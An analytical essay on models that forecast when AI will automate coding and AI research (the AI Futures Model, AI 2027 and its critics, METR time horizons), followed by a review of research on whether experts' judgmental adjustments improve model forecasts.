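Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, and Epoch AI released a similar model called GATE in 2025. According to AI Futures Project, both start, like Cotra's model, with an estimate of the computing power needed to train human-level AI. They then divide research on software and hardware into many tasks. The forecaster enters the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of these tasks and AI that can do them all.

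For each period, the model calculates the share of tasks AI can do. It combines this share with the computing power available for AI workers and for experiments to get the total research input. A formula from growth economics converts that input into better software, and each improvement requires more research than the last. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, which determines the share of tasks AI can do in the next period.

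With Davidson's own inputs, the Full Takeoff Model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Computing and algorithms have both advanced faster than he expected, and with newer data the median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date moved by roughly a decade without any change to the model's structure, much as Cotra's would have if she had entered the true rate of algorithmic progress. GATE gives 2034 with its median inputs.

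Whether the loop runs away depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the research done each month, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. The length of each doubling, as a multiple of the one before, is therefore

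b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and progress slows down unless someone adds more computers. A forecaster who is unsure whether r is above or below 1 can't say whether progress will accelerate or slow down.

### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, combines this kind of loop with METR's time horizons. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of a project's human coders. By the model's definition, a project with no human coders that gave this AI 5% of its computing power would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

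The forecaster starts from METR's trend in time horizons, using the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%, and chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The trend and the chosen horizon imply how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the model calculates when a leading project will have that much. Because the model ties horizons to effective compute and not to calendar time, their growth rate can change. Shortages of chips, investment, energy or new researchers would slow it, while AI's help with coding would speed it up.

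Once AI does all the coding, a project can prepare more experiments than its computers can run. Progress then depends increasingly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from results. The model's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, whose taste equals that of the project's best human researcher. How soon it follows depends on how good AI's taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, how fast that taste improves, and how much limited computing for experiments slows the project.

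The model's dates come from a Monte Carlo simulation. With the input ranges chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its builders, the median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030, and in a tenth of the runs it came after 2062. Unlike The Uncertain Future, the model allows inputs to be correlated. In a run where AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly in research taste, so an early Automated Coder is usually followed by faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, isn't sure this is right, because if the milestone comes late, a huge stock of computers will have built up by then, which could make later progress very fast.

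The project warns that data support only some of the inputs and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its growth | METR's measurements, though forecasters differ over which years to fit |
| Growth of computing power and research staff | Past figures, extended by judgement |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Guess |
| How much easier each doubling of the horizon gets | A theoretical argument for the direction, a guess for the size |
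| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures |
| How much more the best researcher gets from an experiment than the median one | Judgement |

Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. A forecaster can measure the first row of the table every few months and still learn little about the third.

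### A curve that reaches infinity

METR's own extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling comes sooner than the last, even before counting AI's help with research. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T ÷ α, even with infinitely many doublings. The waits below start from METR's November figures, a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

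| Horizon reached | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 9.1 months | 8.7 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 46 months | 35 months | 27 months |
| Infinite | Never | 72 months | 36 months |

(The AI Futures Model applies the shortening to effective compute instead of months, so its dates also depend on how fast effective compute grows.)

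With a constant doubling time, a forecaster who sets the threshold at a horizon of 100 years predicts a date two years later than one who sets it at one year. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the difference is under ten months. Acceleration therefore makes the predicted date depend less on the guessed threshold but more on α, which nobody has measured.

Kokotajlo bases his argument for such a curve on the meaning of a time horizon. On its natural reading, an employer should use the AI for tasks shorter than the horizon and hire a person for longer ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length therefore has an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at constant intervals never becomes infinite, so anyone who expects such an AI to exist must expect the trend to steepen at some point. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that it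 will be gradual. Kokotajlo allows that the horizon might instead jump when researchers discover a new method. A curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is one of countless curves consistent with his argument.

With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching to a constant doubling time delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But a constant doubling time of about four months, as seen in recent data, gave 2030, so the choice of years to fit mattered nearly as much as the shape of the curve.

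Measurements won't soon show which curve is right. In the table, the three curves reach a working month within four weeks of one another, well inside METR's margin of error. They separate clearly only at horizons of many years, and timing people on such tasks would be extremely expensive. Kokotajlo feared that METR might have to give up measuring horizons by 2027. He leaned towards attributing the steepening of METR's trend since 2024 to AI companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives rewards for success, rather than to the accelerating curve. The companies can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their training budget.

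### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The project had used a cruder version of this calculation in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI becoming superhuman. The title is the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were later. One accompanying study modelled when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is stricter than the Automated Coder and requires an AI as productive as the project would be if all its coders matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and each had 30 copies.

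In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model after going through its roughly 300 lines of code. He mainly criticized the accelerating curve, to which the forecasters gave 40% to 45% of the weight. On that curve the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting length. When somebody changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be useless, so the model plainly took too little account of how capable AI was at the time.

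The accelerating curve also reduced the effect of a disagreement between the forecasters on their dates. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought six weeks was enough, a difference of about 80-fold. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those thresholds would be reached 28 months apart, but on the accelerating curve they are reached only eight months apart.

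The Monte Carlo simulation could not reveal any of this because it used fixed values for the starting horizon and the 10% figure, which may have affected the result more than any other number. Hobbhahn had found the same weakness in Cotra's growth rates.

The physicist also disputed the forecasters' reasons for expecting acceleration. They had argued that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two. The physicist doubted that this holds for AI systems, which learn from examples, since there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. The forecasters also argued that companies now release systems sooner after training them, but this is evidence against acceleration. If older systems sat unreleased for months, the true gaps between systems were longer than the release dates suggest, and recent progress has been slower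 than it looks.

Lifland accepted much of this. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, put a range around the 10% figure in a revised version that June, and conceded that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting horizon was very short. He still defended the approach, arguing that nobody can forecast AGI without estimating some important quantities by intuition, and that publishing a model exposes the reasoning better than giving only a date. He also thought a more careful model would have led to much the same view of whether 2027 was plausible.

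Lifland's critics did not object to publishing such models, but they wanted the assumption that largely determined the result stated at the front instead of in an appendix, along with tests showing how much it changed the forecast date. Lifland agreed that the assumption should have been more prominent. The critics were mostly right on the technical points, but this doesn't show that the forecast was too early, since a faulty calculation can still give a date close to the correct one.

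### A correction of up to five years

The project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. With median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the accelerating curve and September 2028 with a constant doubling time. The new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the nearly five-year gap roughly as follows.

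| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| AI gives less help to research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computing for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

Only the first row depends much on new measurements. Horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, which accounts for about seven months of the delay. The project says better modelling of how AI speeds up research changed its views more than the new evidence did.

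The two-year correction came from several mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, but improvements become harder to find. Its builders say they had not realised they were assuming this. They had also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from a bug in the code, and the rest from optimistic interpolation between the present and that milestone.

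The new model also makes it less likely that progress will keep accelerating once AI takes over research. In the old model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new one, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of the runs, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the old model.

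This history is encouraging in one respect for experts deciding whether to use such a model. Because the old model was explicit, outsiders could run it and find its flaws, and its builders could later say how many years each mistake had shifted the forecast. A forecaster working from intuition could also have overlooked the growing difficulty of research, and nobody might ever have noticed. In 2025, one critic objected that the model let research speed up without accounting for the chips that experiments need. The new version includes that limit, which accounts for one year of the delay in the forecast.

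But the same mistakes would have misled anyone who relied on the model in the eight months before its replacement. A forecaster using it in mid-2025 received a full probability curve with no sign that a bug and an unnoticed assumption had moved it by about two years. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date. When fixing the calculation can change the answer that much, an expert should treat the spread of the model's output as the minimum uncertainty, because it leaves out errors in the model's structure.

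The critics did this checking in their spare time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions do it routinely by challenging the core assumptions of influential models, publishing sensitivity tests, and comparing forecasts with outcomes, as people already do with models of the climate and the economy.

### Three revisions in a year

The project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The table gives the forecasters' final median dates for an Automated Coder, which include some personal adjustments to the model's output.

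| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April both men shortened their estimates of how long horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they did so partly because METR had revised its task set and partly because new systems kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the new doubling times, which follow measurements, this cut revises a guess. At a constant four-month doubling time, it moves his forecast about six months earlier.

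By August the forecasters had come to think that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a guide, because it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needed and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

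The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

This threshold is easier to think about than a time horizon, but the starting value is uncertain. METR's own study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found an average uplift of 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 when it starts from 1.04 and September 2027 when it starts from 4. The doubling time is also uncertain because it rests partly on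 the Anthropic survey and a survey seven months earlier, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 1.25. The two surveys sampled different groups, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Kokotajlo's three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance. But he chose the inputs for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured answers they already believed. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people who had never discussed the matter had each used a different method.

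The August revision also changed the question slightly. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but those from August onward assumed that development would go as fast as is technically possible. If a slowdown is at all likely, this assumption makes the dates earlier than they would be in a forecast of what will actually happen.

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, but their forecasts have not converged. They were a little over two years apart at the start of 2026, two years apart in April and 26 months apart in August. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed this out, and one of the forecasters called it somewhat concerning. The model does show part of why they disagree. Kokotajlo, for instance, expects AI's research taste to improve faster than Lifland does. But in a reply to another reader, AI Futures Project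 attributed the biggest remaining difference over the Automated Coder to intuition about how fast coding agents will progress.

### The November surprise

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

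In August, even the fastest of the AI Futures Model's three versions, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, assigned less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. Among those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

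Keeping only the runs that fit new data is a sensible way to use a model if its structure is right. If fewer than 400 of a model's 10,000 runs fit the data, those runs will have unusual inputs. If the speed-up came from something the model leaves out, they match the observed speed for the wrong reason, and their projections for 2027 are of little use. The forecasters looked for an explanation of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

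They therefore compared the filtered result with simpler methods, some of which leave out further speed-up from AI. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has taken over gave late 2027, and its employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028 when extended the same way. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

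The dates are again close to those of the AI 2027 model, which the project spent much of 2025 correcting. The old calculation contained the bug, so this match doesn't show that it was sound. An expert who copied each version's output would have moved their forecast several years later in December 2025, then reversed most of that change within a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but not its size, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that when a forecast depends on exponential growth, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He also thinks many people reacted so strongly to METR's report because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress.

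In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first endorsed the conclusions people drew from METR's report, but now suspects that extra computing for experiments caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, AI itself contributed less than a 1.7-fold acceleration, and the filter kept the wrong runs.

His other objection concerns the step from an AI that outdoes people at AI research to one that outdoes experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Model treats this as a matter of further research progress, though the project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". People who expect a long wait usually think AI will also need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect even if the research is fast. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives neither side a reason to change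 its mind on this point.

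## What happens when experts adjust a model's answer

Each of the people who build the AI Futures Model looks at its probabilities, considers what it leaves out, and then issues an all-things-considered forecast, the one they endorse. The change they make to the model's answer is called a judgmental adjustment. Lifland and Kokotajlo have both explained their adjustments, and researchers in other fields have spent decades measuring whether such adjustments improve forecasts.

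### Two ways to treat one model

In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. AI Futures Project explains that he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress in ways the model did not represent.

He had adjusted the AI 2027 model's answer in the same way. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030. After the project corrected that model, he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

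That is weak evidence for his policy, because he was comparing his forecast with a newer model rather than an actual event. Within a year the comparison had reversed. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project, he had moved his median for an Automated Coder to mid-2030 because of new measurements, slightly earlier than the December output he had thought too early. The 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues made in November implies that a superhuman coder would arrive even earlier, so December 2028 now fits Lifland's expectations better than 2030 does. Both dates are still in the future, and he may yet prove right to have forecast the later one.

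Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model. In December 2025 he noticed that it clashed with his intuition about where AI was heading, and he concluded that his intuition was probably wrong. He widened the model's range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He kept its median, partly because general caution pushed him towards a later date and private information pushed him towards an earlier one. In August he moved the model's date by one month. Events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed of the *AI 2027* story, which pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

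Lifland's policy assumes that undiscovered mistakes usually make a model's date too early. If he had no idea whether they made it too early or too late, he should have widened the range without moving the middle. Modellers can easily overlook obstacles, which is some reason to expect dates that are too early, but they also overlook shortcuts.

An expert can also arrive at a later date without assuming anything about the direction of the mistakes. Brendan Halstead joined the forecast in August, and with his inputs the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that he found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He would get the same result by giving the model 80% of the weight and the rest to a vague alternative that puts the chances at 20% and 40%:

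- by 2030: (0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 60%
- by 2035: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 80%

The forecast moves later because the vague alternative spreads much of its probability over later decades.

Kokotajlo's policy assumes that his intuition adds little to what he has already put into the model, which is plausible because he chose the inputs. Lifland also chose his inputs, so his adjustment may count his caution twice. His distrust of models may have led him to pick cautious inputs and then to move the model's forecast later.

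Some of Lifland's other adjustments have a more specific basis. With his inputs, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He could name these missing factors and the direction of their effect, but he could do neither for "unknown mistakes". Studies of other forecasters suggest that this difference matters.

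### Formulas against experts

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before anyone modelled AI timelines. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a simple statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether prisoners would break parole. The rule did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one study. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The rules were clearly more accurate in nearly half the studies, and the experts in only eight.

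Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule it. However, experts treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

A formula fitted to an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality-test scores to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that weighted the scores as that person seemed to weight them, without using the patients' diagnoses. The formulas' answers had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' own judgements. People weigh the same evidence differently from one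 case to the next, and a formula removes that inconsistency.

Robyn Dawes reported a larger gain in university admissions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979). An admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the students' performance. A formula imitating the committee reached 0.25. Adding up applicants' test scores, grades and the quality of their previous college, with equal weight on each, reached 0.48, so the committee was looking at useful information but combining it badly.

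Researchers could imitate an AI expert in the same way. They would ask the expert when human-level AI would arrive under fifty imagined combinations of computing growth, algorithmic progress and spending, then fit a formula to the answers. The formula would remove the expert's inconsistency but keep any mistaken belief the expert applied consistently. Nobody could yet check its weights against real outcomes, because human-level AI has not arrived.

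### What sales forecasters do to their software's figures

Researchers have studied how experts adjust a model's output mostly at companies that forecast their sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software forecast a product's sales from past sales, and staff could then change the figure if, for example, they knew of a coming promotion. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

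Most of the forecasts came from the retailer, whose staff adjusted only about one in ten, so there is less evidence on adjustment than the total suggests. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, reports about 12,900 adjusted forecasts. The table shows their typical (median) error as a percentage of actual sales.

| Staff's change | Software's error | Error after the change | Changes in the right direction |
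|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 66% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 72% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 49% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 80% |

Lowering the figure helped in both groups. Raising it helped the manufacturers in the typical case, but some increases were so far off that the mean error rose from 29% to 40%. The most likely explanation is that staff who had planned a promotion, or had listened to colleagues in marketing, were too optimistic about its effect.

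Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, sales exceeded the software's figure 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that people make large changes only when they have good information, because managers will notice if one fails. Staff seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. In the 2006 analysis, however, staff overreacted more as the changes grew.

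For the three manufacturers together, adjustment cut the mean error by only 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned increases, the error would have fallen by about 9 points across all the forecasts that staff changed, more than twice as much. Fildes and Goodwin put the reduction at more than 20 points, but their figure applies only to the forecasts that staff lowered, which were 3,392 of the 7,405 they changed (20.3 × 3,392 ÷ 7,405 ≈ 9).

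The retailer's poor result is partly excusable because its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 even if they expected to sell 500, and they called both numbers "forecasts". AI forecasters can also confuse two different quantities if a model gives a date on the assumption that nobody slows development and the expert adjusts it towards the date they actually expect.

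When the retailer's staff lowered one of the software's forecasts, they cut the mean error from 41% to 29%, but simply repeating the previous week's sales would have given 25%. The software was so poor that staff could improve on it and still do worse than this simple rule. Similarly, an expert who improves on an elaborate model of AI progress might still do worse than a plain trend line.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, have since re-analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustment typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Again, lowering forecasts worked better than raising them, especially when the reductions were large. The main reason to let staff adjust forecasts is that they may have information the software lacks, but there was only weak evidence that they used such information well. They seemed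 instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or carried little information.

Economists have a better record. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the forecasts of four prominent forecasters, who adjusted their models' results, with those of three unadjusted models. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate. Because the forecasters might have had better models, the article also compared adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models. Adjustment still helped more often than not, though with significant exceptions.

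Laboratory experiments help explain the mixed results. According to the 2006 paper, people often change a statistical forecast even when they have no additional information, partly because they see patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept doing so while a display showed them that the changes were reducing their accuracy and costing them money. When people had reliable news of a coming event, such as a promotion, their changes usually helped. A forecasting textbook, OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, accordingly recommends adjusting when there is significant extra information and advises against adjusting to correct a pattern the model seems to have missed.

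By that standard, Lifland's allowance for data shortages is better supported than his other reason for a later date, the allowance for unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo's one-month change in August resembles the small adjustments that made little difference to sales forecasts. The finding about direction is harder to apply because, while a sales manager hopes for high sales, it isn't obvious whether forecasters would hope for an early or a late date for advanced AI, particularly if they are worried about AI and also work on it full time.

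### Averaging instead of adjusting

An expert can also make a separate forecast and average it with the model's unadjusted one. The best-known test of this is *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, which compared managers with simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the manager and the model in all five. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone, a gain of 16%. Their rule of thumb was to weight the two equally.

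Averaging works when the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose an expert and a model are each typically four years off when they date some AI milestone, and neither leans early or late overall. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of the midpoint is

4 × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

When two sources' errors are unrelated, one source is often too early when the other is too late, so their mistakes partly cancel. Less cancels when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both sources are then usually wrong in the same direction.

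| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the midpoint | Gain over either source | Averaging still beats the better source if the other's error is larger by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 years | 29% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 3.8 years | 5% | 11% |

The last column covers cases where one source is more accurate than the other. Averaging the two forecasts beats using the more accurate one alone if the larger typical error, divided by the smaller, is below √(3 + ρ²) − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For example, an expert who is typically off by four years gains from averaging with a model that is typically off by six, provided their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation were 0.8, averaging with the same model would make the expert's forecast worse.

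For AI timelines, an expert's errors and their model's errors are probably highly correlated. Kokotajlo's beliefs about how fast AI is improving shape both his intuition and the inputs he gives the model, so a mistaken belief affects both. An expert would gain more by averaging their forecast with that of a model someone else had built and filled in. Even then, both could share an error common to the whole field, as experts and models did when they forecast the cost of clean energy.

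Averaging also requires an expert to settle on a date before seeing the model's. A forecaster who has spent months building a model and trying out its inputs can no longer give an independent date.

### Staying too close and giving up too soon

Experts can adjust a forecast badly by anchoring, which means starting from a number they have been shown and not moving far enough from it. The 2006 paper tested for this by checking whether the size of the software's forecast helped predict the error in the final one. It divided the adjusted forecasts into ten groups, and in seven of them staff had given the software's figure too much weight. An earlier laboratory study by two of the same researchers found the opposite problem, with people ignoring the statistical forecast when they allowed for promotions.

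Lifland's forecasts show how much a model can influence someone who openly distrusts it. His median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, when the AI 2027 model came out. It moved to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to that model, and to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from its replacement. Much of this four-year change therefore came from corrections to a calculation. He had adjusted the old model's date for a superhuman coder by one to two years, but the next version's date was about three years later than the old one's, so his adjustment then seemed to have removed only part of the error. This was not necessarily anchoring, since it is reasonable to learn from a model. But a forecaster who adjusts a model's date only a little will keep most of its error.

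Experts can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a useful model because they have seen it make errors. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, people used data from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They could bet a bonus on a statistical model's predictions or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make predictions, and so seen it err, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Across the experiments, human forecasters made 15% to 97% more error than the model.

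In a follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its output, even slightly. Adjustments may therefore be worth allowing even when they don't themselves improve accuracy. If a planner would otherwise ignore a good model, letting the planner move its answer by a few per cent does little harm.

An expert could reasonably trust models of AI timelines less after seeing their errors. The AI 2027 model had a bug, and its successor gave a very low probability to the pace of research that METR reported in November. But it would be a mistake to conclude that intuition is safer without checking how wrong it was over the same period.

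### Forecasters who could see a machine's forecast

The largest direct test of people forecasting with and without a model came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams built systems that combined human and machine forecasts of world events. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results from one of these systems, which 1,085 people used over eight months to forecast 398 questions. Some could see a machine's forecast for a question, while others saw only the historical data.

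Skilled forecasters who could see the machine's forecasts did better than those who had only historical data. The comparison is fair because both groups had that data. This setup is close to what Muehlhauser suggested, since people still made the judgement and used the model only to inform it. The whole system also beat a purely human baseline, but part of that gain came from how it weighted and combined everyone's forecasts, rather than from individuals forecasting better.

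Other recent results are less favourable. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, summarise 21 new studies and call human judgement "a double-edged sword". In one study, on retail sales, receiving advanced statistical forecasts did not consistently make people more accurate. The introduction's overall view is that people add most when they know something the model doesn't, or when conditions change so abruptly that the model's fixed numbers no longer apply.

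### How much carries over to AI timelines

All of these successes come from tasks that people repeat. A company forecasts the same products every month, and the competition's questions had answers within months, so researchers could count how often adjustments helped. An adjustment to a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive can be checked only once, and one result isn't enough to distinguish good judgement from luck.

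The lack of outcomes also rules out some of the best remedies. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) describes a method by Brau and colleagues in which a person adjusts the forecast and a machine then corrects the person's usual bias. It beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and in most tests inside companies. But the machine has to learn the bias from earlier adjustments whose results are known. Advanced AI hasn't arrived yet, so nobody can calculate whether Lifland, for example, usually adjusts its arrival date too late, or by how much.

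The same gap weakens the case for deferring to a model. Meehl's formulas did well largely because statisticians had fitted them to hundreds of known outcomes. The AI Futures Model contains several numbers that its builders call guesses, so it is partly expert judgement written as a calculation. It applies that judgement consistently, which was also the advantage of Goldberg's formulas, but Goldberg's gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31. Experts on AI also know of many things that the models omit, such as lawsuits, export controls and the plans of particular companies, and any of these might justify overriding a model, as the broken leg does in Meehl's example.

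In another study from the special issue, Hardy and colleagues tested a method for making predictions where no outcome data exist. They showed people a model's forecasts and also fitted a formula to people's judgements, and reported that the two aids had complementary effects. People forecasting AI face a version of this problem, since they have data on today's systems but must predict the behaviour of systems unlike them. However, Hardy and colleagues could check their participants' answers afterwards, and the gap between today's AI and human-level AI may be much larger than any gap in an experiment.

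Forecasters could still build a record on questions that resolve sooner. Each time they adjusted a model's forecast of, say, next year's time horizon, they could write down the model's figure, their own figure and the reason for the difference, and later score both figures. Cotra's two adjustments to METR's trend in early 2026 could start such a record, and only the smaller one seems to have helped. After a few dozen cases, a forecaster would know whether the adjustments they made for specific reasons did better than those they made out of general unease. Fildes and Goodwin recommended much the same to companies. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

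People who work on AI forecasting think that models and judgement should be combined. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then respond again. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the final ratings. Methods that combine statistics with judgement had the highest average score for importance, 4.52 out of 5. Expert adjustment scored 3.80 for importance and 4.6 for feasibility, the highest feasibility score of any method.

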